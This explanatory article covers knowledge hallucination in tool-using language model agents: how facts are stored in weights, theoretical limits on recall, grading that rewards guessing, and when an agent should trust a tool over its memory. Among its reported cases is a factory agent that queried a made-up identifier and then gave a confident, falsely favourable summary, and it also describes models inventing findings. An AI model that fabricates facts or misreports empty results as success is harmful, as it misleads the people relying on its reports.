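# Knowledge hallucination in language model agents with tools: answering from memory, from context and from tools

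## What knowledge hallucination is in an agent with tools

A knowledge hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces because what it learned in training was inadequate for the question, or because it applied that knowledge to the wrong case. An agent is a program in which a language model can both write replies and call tools, such as a search engine or a company database. It can answer a factual question from what the model learned in training, from text already supplied to it, or by using a tool, and these answers do not always agree.

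*From LLM to Conversational Agent* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes RAISE, a sales chatbot from the Chinese property company Beike. RAISE's prompts include an example exchange in which a buyer asks what year a particular house was built. The question has a single right answer, which the company probably has on file but which may never have appeared on the public web.

### How facts get into the weights

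A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training on an enormous body of text adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's lesson for general readers, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, describes factual recall as a side-effect of learning to predict text. For example, a model is better at continuing "The capital of France is" if its weights link France to Paris, so training creates that link.

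Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) tracked this process in a small model they trained on invented biographies. Each fictitious person had a unique name and six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. No attribute followed from another, so the model could get them right reliably only by storing them. The researchers tested it on sentences with new wording to rule out rote repetition.

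The model learned in three stages. It quickly picked up the general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. It then stalled at the best performance possible from those statistics alone, and the stall lasted longer when the data contained more people. It began to attach the right attributes to the right names only after the stall.

As soon as the model could recall people from its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the data. It was less confident about them than about the people it had learned, but it no longer fell back on the general statistics, as a well-calibrated model would. This is a toy model with 44 million weights (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and real training text is far messier. Still, the result suggests that false recall may be a by-product of true recall, rather than a separate defect that someone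 could simply remove.

A model's parametric knowledge, or more loosely its memory, is what it can recall from its trained weights. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without tools or documents. A model that is asked the buyer's question closed-book has very little relevant information. It may have processed thousands of sentences about construction years but none about this house. It can still produce a fluent sentence that gives a year, such as 2015.

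*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 guesses like this, using 200 questions that the model had failed in all five closed-book attempts. Without tools, the model gave a confident wrong answer to 62% of them. When it could choose whether to call tools, the figure fell to 41%.

### The context as "working memory"

A fact can also be in the context window, which holds all the text a model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* contrasts this with the training data and calls it a "working memory", in quotation marks. The phrase is an analogy with human psychology and does not refer to a separate part of the model. The context window contains only text, which the surrounding program sends to the model again at every turn. Products that seem to remember a user from one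 week to the next save written notes and insert them into the next conversation.

Current Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. According to the same guide, accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills.

Working memory in an agent covers more than the conversation. Liu and colleagues divide RAISE's into four parts:

- a system prompt with the agent's role, instructions and tool descriptions
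- the conversation so far, with a record of the steps taken on the current request
- a scratchpad of background facts and earlier tool results
- examples of past questions and answers, which the program retrieves because they resemble the current one

All of it counts as working memory, wherever it came from and whether or not it is true.

### The agent loop

Most agents today follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out in a form that is still easy to recognise. At each step *t* the agent has a context made up of everything it has observed and done so far:

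$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here each *o* is an observation from outside and each *a* is an action. The model chooses the next action given that context. ReAct added ordinary language to the possible actions. A "thought", such as a note to find the construction year next, changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context and so influences the next step. A tool call returns text or data, called the tool return, which also joins the context.

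In the original experiments, the tool was a deliberately crude interface to Wikipedia. The model could search for a page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. Current products are far more capable, but the loop is much the same. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

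A tool return therefore becomes part of working memory the moment it arrives, and the model still has to read it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this in a formula for retrieval-augmented generation, the common arrangement in which a program fetches documents and the model answers with them in view. Closed-book, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is simply $P_\theta(a \mid q)$, where θ stands for the weights. With a collection of documents *D* it becomes

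$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{d \in D} P_\theta(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, D)$$

For each document, the formula takes the probability that the model gives the answer with that document in context and multiplies it by the probability that the retriever returns the document. The same weights θ appear in both expressions. Retrieval changes what the model reads, but the weights still determine how the model turns that text into an answer, and nothing in the formula requires the answer to follow the document.

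ReAct also provided early evidence of how tools affect hallucination. The researchers tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on questions that each needed facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They then read 100 attempts made with the Wikipedia tool and 100 made by step-by-step reasoning without it, with each set split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without the tool and none of the failures with it.

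Other failures replaced them. With the tool, searches that returned nothing useful made up 23% of failures, and reasoning errors made up 47%, compared with 16% without it. Over the whole question set, the agent scored slightly lower with the tool, 27.4% against 29.4%. The model is long obsolete and so are the percentages, but a tool may still replace one kind of error with another.

### Four ways to answer the buyer

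An agent with this loop can respond to the buyer's question in several ways. It may skip the tools and guess "2015" from memory. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that, without a reasoning step, a coordinating model with access to tools often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it.

The agent may instead look up the house. In one of the RAISE prompts, it calls a tool named House Information with the house's listing number. The tool returns a full record: two bedrooms, 88 square meters, fifth floor of nine, a price of 1.94 million yuan, construction year 2020. The agent tells the buyer that the house was built in 2020 and offers a viewing.

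If the agent fetched that record earlier in the conversation, it can read the year from its scratchpad instead of calling the tool again. This answer comes from working memory and is as accurate as the record.

In another version from Liu and colleagues, the scratchpad holds only the sales consultant's details, but the retrieved examples include an old exchange in which a user asked the same question and the agent replied that the house dated from 2020. Nothing in the example identifies the house. In the prompt's sample reasoning, the agent notes that the example matches the customer's question and copies the answer. The year happens to match the database in this demonstration, but it may not in other cases, because the program picks examples by their similarity to the conversation, and two buyers can ask the same question about different houses. A wrong answer reached this way would come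 from the retrieved example rather than the model's weights. The advice to answer from working memory is therefore sound only if the text there is about the right house.

Finally, the database may have no entry. The agent should then say that the year is not in the records, and perhaps offer to ask the seller. Telling the user that the answer is unknown, or that the agent cannot find it, is called abstention. Liu and colleagues added scenes to their training data in which the tools do not return the needed fact.

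However, abstaining can mean losing a correct answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* also describes models that abandon a correct remembered answer because a tool returned nothing. Abstaining loses little when the question is about an anonymous flat, but if the buyer had asked about the Eiffel Tower, an empty row in a property database would be a poor reason to withhold the date.

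A model that relies only on its own confidence to decide when to abstain can end up withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

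### Inadequate knowledge, misapplied knowledge, and errors of other kinds

In their January 2024 paper on RAISE, Liu and colleagues use the term "knowledge hallucination" for agents. They trace these false statements to "inadequate or misapplied knowledge" from pre-training, the initial training on general text. They do not explain the phrase further, but "inadequate" and "misapplied" describe different faults.

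A model's knowledge is inadequate when the model never learned the fact, or when the fact has changed since training. For example, the model probably never learned what year an ordinary house was built. It might have learned the asking price from a listing in its training text, but the price may have fallen since.

A model misapplies knowledge when it attaches something true it learned to the wrong case. Suppose the house belongs to the second phase of a development, and the training text contained several articles about the first phase, completed in 2012. The model answers 2012, which is when a different building was completed.

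When knowledge is missing, a model with a good sense of its own gaps could in principle notice and call a tool. When knowledge is misapplied, the model does have a well-learned fact to recall, so a check that tests only whether it can recall something won't catch the error. A single wrong answer seldom reveals which fault produced it. "2012" could also be a blind guess, and telling the two apart takes further closed-book questions, for instance about the first phase.

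Researchers also disagree about whether every such error is a hallucination. Yona and colleagues would use the term only for confident errors, so they would call "possibly 2012, but I have not checked" a hypothesis, even if it is false. The definition in the RAISE paper makes no exception for hedged errors. A hedged error is more useful to a buyer than a confident one, but studies that count all wrong answers will report different rates for the same model than studies that count only confident ones.

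Tool hallucination is a different error. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as selecting a nonexistent or irrelevant tool, or generating invalid arguments for a real one. In the example, the agent might call a "Building Age" tool that Beike never provided. It would make this mistake in the request, before any fact about the house has come up.

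But the causes overlap. Qi and colleagues gave two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, a list of tools that always included one suitable tool. The models picked a wrong or unavailable tool for 19% to 23% of requests under the original tool names, and for 48% to 50% when an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the familiar one. Habits from training overrode the list in the context, much as a remembered fact can override a document.

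An agent can also have the right document in its context and misread it. If the record listed construction in 2020 and a renovation in 2023, and the agent gave the buyer 2023 as the construction year, better knowledge in the weights might not have helped. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) draws on an older distinction that applies here, between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the input the model was given.

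In practice the errors occur together. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports a case from a simulated factory at Siemens. A user asked an agent for quality problems at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for BOND-1, an identifier that did not exist; the station's real identifier was S4. The query returned zero rows, which the agent took to mean that there had been no failures. It then wrote a confident summary praising the station, which had the worst record on the line that week.

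The same error was common in a test of 72 tool calls where the model could type any identifier. It made up the identifier in 43% of them. When a property chatbot's lookup returns nothing, the company may have no record of the house, or the chatbot may have mistyped the listing number and asked about a house that does not exist. The chatbot should rule out the second possibility before it abstains.

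Yona and colleagues say that tools solve a storage problem but introduce a control problem. The model no longer has to hold every construction year in its weights, but something must still determine when it looks one up and how far it trusts the result. Three questions remain: why memory fails and for which facts, whether the agent should prefer a tool's result when it conflicts with memory, and whether training can instil that preference without also teaching the agent to accept whatever a tool returns.

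## Theory: why facts stored in a model's weights run out

A model's training text may contain too little about a fact for the model to learn it. Even if the text covers everything, the weights can store only a limited number of facts. Theorists have quantified both limits, mostly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can infer from other knowledge. The construction year of an ordinary house is nearly as arbitrary, although a model might narrow it down from the neighbourhood.

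### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower limit on how often a model that predicts text well can be expected to produce falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". The result applies to base models, which have gone through pre-training but no further training on how to behave.

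They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training data contain no errors. Training and test questions come from the same distribution, so Einstein's birthday comes up often in both and a private person's rarely does. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in training, divided by the total number *N* of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

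$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples are singletons. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term depends on the size of the collection. With 100 million examples it subtracts 1.5 points, and a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples it subtracts almost 12 points, and the minimum error rate drops below 8%. With ten thousand examples the bound falls below zero, so it rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues give a round figure of at least 20% for this case, which the bound approaches as the collection grows.

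The proof holds even if the model remembers the birthdays it saw only once. It uses Alan Turing's finding that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If a fifth of the training examples are birthdays seen only once, about a fifth of future questions will be about people who never appeared in training. The model can only guess their birthdays, as the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues did for people outside its data. In this example, a model that remembered every date it had seen and guessed the rest would be wrong about 19.9% of the time, which agrees with an upper bound that Kalai and colleagues also prove.

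Pre-training pushes the model to guess about the strangers instead of saying "I don't know". The term δ compares the probability that the model gives to its more confident responses with how often those responses occur in the training distribution. If the training text always gives a date, a model that abstained on a fifth of the questions would have a δ of about 0.2, and the floor would vanish. But that model would be worse at predicting the text. Pre-training rewards prediction, so it pushes δ towards zero.

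Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2023 version of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds a condition on the probabilities of unseen statements. The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, on publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), suggests that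 a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

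Their remedy is to print the scoring rule in the question and to charge for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a mistake costs three points, and a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −3.

The *Nature* paper tests the incentive on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025. The researchers added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, which a leaderboard would have recorded as a decline. With a one-point penalty for each error, the same safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the researchers stated a penalty of three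 or nine points in the question, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining every time.

So a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a useful fix. It is harder to say how much of the hallucination in released models comes from this pressure, and finding out would take training experiments.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces hallucinations, but their argument about grading applies to any language model, including one that retrieves documents. When a search fails to produce a confident answer, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. If the property database has no row for the buyer's house, the model might earn a point by answering "2015" but can't earn one by answering "not in our records". Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with other kinds of error, such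 as miscounting the letters in a word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, states that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or search ability, because nobody can find the answers to some questions.

### How many facts fit in the weights

Even if the training text repeats every fact many times, so that there are no singletons, a model of fixed size can store only a limited number of facts. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

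The proof is a counting argument. Picture a table with a row for each name and a column for each attribute, such as birthplace. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. To be able to learn any possible table, it needs at least one setting for each. If attribute *a* can take $|V_a|$ values and there are $|\mathcal{N}|$ names, this requires

$$P \;\geq\; \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a} \log_2 |V_a|$$

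The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

In Houliston and colleagues' test data, each invented person has a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). That comes to about 31 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. The researchers cite measurements suggesting that language models store only about 2 bits per parameter in practice, so each fact would take about four parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could then hold some 1.8 billion such facts, if it held nothing else.

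That ceiling is high, but a real model also has to fit grammar, reasoning and everything else into the same weights. However, real facts are less random than the theorem assumes. In an experiment where family members shared a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to reach the same recall.

A model that can query a database escapes the limit. Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that answers any question about such a table in four steps:

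1. It recognises the attribute from the fixed wording of the question, for example "Where was … born?"
2. It writes the opening of a database query for that attribute.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
4. When the database returns a value, it copies the value into the answer.

This takes at most eight transformer blocks, the repeated layers of such a model. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. It doesn't depend on how many people are in the database, because the model stores a procedure for looking things up, which is the same for any number of people.

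The researchers then trained small models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. Models that had to memorise facts needed about 8 extra parameters per extra fact to reach 95% recall, roughly twice what the 2-bit figure implies. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed rose until around 1,000 facts, then levelled off.

Below that point, the models with a database also memorised facts instead of looking them up. On a database of new people, they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. They learned the general rule for writing queries only when there were enough facts to make memorising harder than using the database.

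Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 of these invented facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and the smaller models lost most. Learning to look the facts up with a query left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps once the dataset was large enough. But a model that looks facts up has to write a query and wait for the result each time it needs one.

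### Why a full memory produces confident errors

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, forgetting some facts and abstaining on them is not the best use of a model's limited memory. In the paper's setting, the model has seen every true statement, and true statements are a tiny, random fraction of the plausible ones. The model has to give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. The paper measures error by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

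The optimal model gives every true statement the same high confidence. It gives most false statements zero confidence, but gives a fraction *q* of them the same confidence as true ones. The memory needed per fact is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. With 10 bits per fact, one false statement in 1,024 gets the same confidence as a true one. Any confidence threshold that rejects these false statements also rejects all the true ones.

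Guo and Li trained tiny transformers to recognise about 15,000 random strings of letters and found that, as predicted, the models were highly confident in some false strings. They saw a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on the identification numbers of real books. Both tasks are narrow, and the model judges statements rather than writing them, but the results suggest that better data and better calibration would not be enough by themselves. Guo and Li note that an external store helps because the weights no longer have to hold the facts.

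Large models may have enough room for well-documented facts, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

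Rare facts were harder to recall than common ones, even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63% from the least visited pages and 85% from the most visited. When models built for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly.

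This complicates the capacity argument but doesn't refute it, because one would expect a model to remember facts from Wikipedia best, and most houses don't have a Wikipedia page. It does mean that a wrong closed-book answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

### Models trained to look facts up from the start

If memorising is wasteful, one could try to prevent it during pre-training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o first marked up 1,000 documents, inserting a database lookup before each fact about a person, place or other entity. After filtering out the worst examples, the researchers trained a smaller model on the rest and used it to mark up the whole corpus. The markup also produced the database, which has 54.6 million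 entries.

In the marked-up text, the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" contains a query for Napoleon's birth date and the returned value just before the date itself. The new model trains on this text by predicting the next token as usual, with one change to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The factor $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The model isn't trained to predict the value inside the lookup, so training does little to make it store that value. It is still trained to write the right query and to use the value in the sentence that follows.

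Zhao and colleagues compared these limited memory language models with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing end of a factual statement. The PopQA questions they used are about obscure entities.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
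| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited memory, 382 million parameters | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| The same with its database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

With its database, the small model nearly matches one 18 times its size on two of the tests and does far better on obscure entities. It does about as well as the ordinary model on five tests of general language understanding. In a comparison using a slightly smaller model, conventional retrieval of whole Wikipedia articles did much better than the database on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%) but worse on the other two tests.

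Without the database, the model does worse than an ordinary one, most clearly on T-REx. It still gets 38.5% there, so the training reduced memorisation without eliminating it. Lookups add tokens, so training and use both take more compute. The method covers only facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value, and these experiments don't show how it would work at the scale of current commercial models.

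Losing the fallback has some benefit, because when a limited memory model looks up something outside its database, the lookup fails in a way the surrounding program can detect. An ordinary model in the same position may answer from memory instead.

### Knowledge cutoffs

Changing an entry in such a database changes the next answer, whereas an ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training ends. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing new. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, so its most recent knowledge was almost a year old at release. The cutoff is only approximate for any given subject. People keep writing about events for years afterwards, so the training data are likely to cover the last few months before the cutoff thinly.

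A model may not detect that a fact has changed, because its weights stay the same when the world changes. Suppose a town had the same mayor for twelve years and elected a new one after the training cutoff. The old mayor's name appeared in the training data thousands of times, so the model produces it with high confidence, and a confidence check would miss the error. If the election took place shortly before the cutoff, the training data includes the new name, but the old one may still outnumber it a hundred to one.

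The once-seen-fact bound doesn't predict this error either, because it assumes that answers that were right in training are still right when a user asks. The mayor's name is wrong even though it appeared many times in the training data.

The model can sometimes learn which kinds of fact tend to change, such as mayors and asking prices, and which mostly don't, such as construction years. An agent that has today's date in its context could use this to decide that a price needs checking, however sure it is of the old one. It would have to base that decision on the type of question, because a measure of confidence in the particular answer doesn't show whether that kind of fact tends to change.

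### The assumptions about the tool

Houliston and colleagues' case for lookup depends on a retrieval system that is correct by definition. It returns the true value when the query has the right form and an error message when it does not. The model they construct copies whatever comes back. If the property database gave 2012 for a house built in 2020, the model would report 2012, and the theorem includes no way to detect the mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval can go wrong in practice, because their database contains noise and a lookup that accepts approximate matches can return the wrong entry.

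The theorem also assumes that the model uses what the tool returns. It proves that weights with this behaviour exist, but not that a commercial model's training would find them. The experiments hardly tested this assumption, because the people were invented and even the pre-trained models had learned nothing about their birthplaces that could conflict with the returned value. An agent does face a conflict when it has read thousands of times that one person is mayor and a tool then returns another name.

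## Arguments over whether an agent should trust its tools above its memory

An agent faces a knowledge conflict when, for example, a tool returns one name for a city's mayor and the model remembers another. The simplest policy is deference, in which the agent adopts the tool's answer whether or not it is correct. Hardly anyone argues that an agent should always keep its remembered answer instead. Researchers disagree over whether the agent should always defer or decide case by case, and much of the disagreement is about how well a model can judge its own memory.

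### Reasons to prefer the tool, and exceptions

Some facts cannot be in a model's weights. Gruppetta (2026), in *3. How can words turn into actions?*, gives the example of someone asking an agent whether they will need a raincoat tomorrow. A model that finished training months ago was not trained on tomorrow's forecast, or on the price that a seller lowered this morning. Other facts are old enough to be in the training data but concern only one case, like the year a buyer's house was built.

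Tool output can also include a source that a person can open. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written. Claude said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but it was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. He caught the mistake only because the work was his own, and he now asks for the original source of every answer, a check that takes him about two minutes. Sources make errors easier to find, which would be a reason to trust tools even if they were no more accurate than memory. This argument depends on someone opening the source and on the source supporting the agent's claim.

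But a tool can return a wrong answer that looks right. The property database may not include the latest sale. Gruppetta points out that an agent can also fill in all the right fields and still request the wrong thing. If the person with the raincoat lives in Cambridge, England, and the agent requests the forecast for Cambridge, Massachusetts, the weather service will return a good forecast for the wrong city.

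Memory is sometimes the only available check on what a tool returns. A model that remembers that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 can recognise "1989" on a web page as a typing error, whereas an agent that always defers to its tools would repeat it.

### The arithmetic of two sources

Suppose that, for some kind of question, memory is right with probability *m* and the tool with probability *t*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. An agent that always follows the tool is right with probability *t*. An agent that always picked the correct answer whenever either source had it would fail only when both were wrong, so its score would be

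$$1 - (1-m)(1-t)$$

The table works this out for a good tool alongside a weak memory, and for two mediocre sources.

| | *m* = 0.4, *t* = 0.9 | *m* = 0.6, *t* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Only the tool right | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Only memory right | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Score if the agent always follows the tool | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score with perfect choice | 0.94 | 0.84 |

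With the good tool, even perfect judgment gains only four points over blind deference. With two mediocre sources it gains 24.

No real agent chooses perfectly, though. Say that it overrides the tool in a fraction *r* of the cases where only memory is right and, by mistake, in a fraction *f* of the cases where only the tool is right. Its score is then

$$t + r\,m(1-t) - f\,t(1-m)$$

Overriding the tool helps only if *r*/*f* is greater than *t*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *t*)]. For the two mediocre sources, this threshold is 1, so any ability to tell the cases apart helps. For the good tool, the threshold is 13.5.

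An agent with *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2 is a moderately good judge of its own memory. With the mediocre tool, its score rises from 0.60 to about 0.70. With the good tool, its score falls from 0.90 to about 0.82, because in every hundred questions it corrects two or three of the tool's answers but replaces about eleven correct ones with wrong ones. So a crude rule of deferring to the tool can beat case-by-case judgment when the tool is much better than the memory.

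These averages don't show how accuracy differs between kinds of question. Imagine that half of an agent's questions are about famous, stable facts, which its memory gets right 98% of the time, and half are about a company's own records, which its memory gets right 5% of the time. The tool is right 80% of the time on both. An agent that always follows the tool would be right 80% of the time, while one that uses memory for the famous facts and the tool for the records would be right 89% of the time. The second agent only has to recognise the kind of question, not assess its confidence in each answer.

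The assumption of independent errors is often unrealistic. A search engine may return the same web pages that the model read in training, or copies of them, so a widely repeated mistake can appear in both the model's memory and the search results. Suppose that each source is still right 60% of the time, but that both give the same wrong answer on 30% of questions. Then both are right on 50% of questions and exactly one is right on 20%. An agent that always picked the right source when the two disagreed would now score 0.70 instead of 0.84.

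Agreement between the sources is also much weaker evidence when they share mistakes. If errors are independent and there are many wrong years to choose from, two sources that give the same year are very probably right. With the shared mistakes, they agree on 80% of questions but are both right on only 50%, so an agreed answer has a 62.5% chance of being correct, which is barely better than either source alone. If memory and tool were wrong on exactly the same questions, the second source would add nothing. But if memory fails mostly on recent events and the tool mostly on ambiguous names, they will seldom fail together, and perfect choice between them scores higher than the formula for independent errors suggests.

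When both sources are wrong, the agent should abstain, because choosing either one gives a wrong answer. It cannot observe directly that both are wrong, but disagreement between them is a clue. If two wrong answers never coincide, the sources disagree on 64% of questions in both columns of the table. When the good tool disagrees with memory, the tool is right 84% of the time. When the two mediocre sources disagree, each is right 37.5% of the time, and neither is right in the remaining 25% of cases.

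The agent's best choice then depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Under the rule from Kalai and colleagues that deducts three points for a wrong answer, the agent should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. It should follow the good tool even when memory disagrees. With two mediocre sources, it should answer only when they agree. That policy scores 0.36 per question, whereas always following the mediocre tool scores −0.60. But if both sources make the same mistake, the agent will give the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

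Lookups also take time and money. If memory would answer a question correctly with probability *p* and the tool with probability *t*, an agent that defers to the tool gains *t* − *p* in accuracy on average. If *p* is 0.95 and *t* is 0.9, deferring lowers accuracy even when the lookup is free. An agent that always chose the correct answer when either source had it would gain (1 − *p*)*t*, or 0.045, which may still not justify the time and money. A short biography can contain forty factual claims, and few users would wait while an agent checked each one separately.

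### The argument that tools make self-knowledge more important

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a May 2026 position paper by Yona and colleagues, is the fullest argument against a fixed preference between tools and memory. They argue that an agent can solve the control problem that tools create only if it has metacognition, meaning that it is aware of its own uncertainty and acts on it.

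An agent that can judge when its memory is reliable could search only when its confidence is low, and express doubt when a document contradicts an answer it is confident in. Without that ability, the program around the model has to decide when to search, using rules of thumb about types of query. Most benchmarks don't reveal whether a model has this ability, because they score the final answer. A model with an excellent search engine may seldom hallucinate even if it can't identify which answers it could have given without searching.

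Yona and colleagues distinguish two measures of how well a model judges its own memory, calibration and discrimination. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because its confidence can't help pick out the wrong answers. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

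In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The agent in the arithmetic above, with *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, has an AUROC of 0.70 if its confidence can only be high or low. That is at the bottom of the published range, and the agent's overrides made a good tool's answers worse. In the simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%. At 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. The share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, which is higher than the paper reports for any method on questions that depend on knowledge.

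Yona and colleagues therefore set a more modest goal, faithful uncertainty, in which the model's wording matches how consistently it would give the same answer. For example, "I am not sure" should mean that it might well give a different answer if asked again. This requires the model to report its own state accurately, which is easier in principle than determining whether that state matches the world. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers, abstaining on all of them would avoid forty errors but lose sixty correct answers. Hedging would keep the correct answers and let the user know that all hundred need checking.

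An imperfect sense of uncertainty is less damaging in an agent that can search than in one that can only abstain. If the agent wrongly doubts a correct answer and looks it up, it wastes a search but can still give the correct answer. The argument for metacognition seems stronger for deciding when to search than for deciding when to override a tool, because an agent that wrongly doubts a correct tool result can replace it with a wrong memory.

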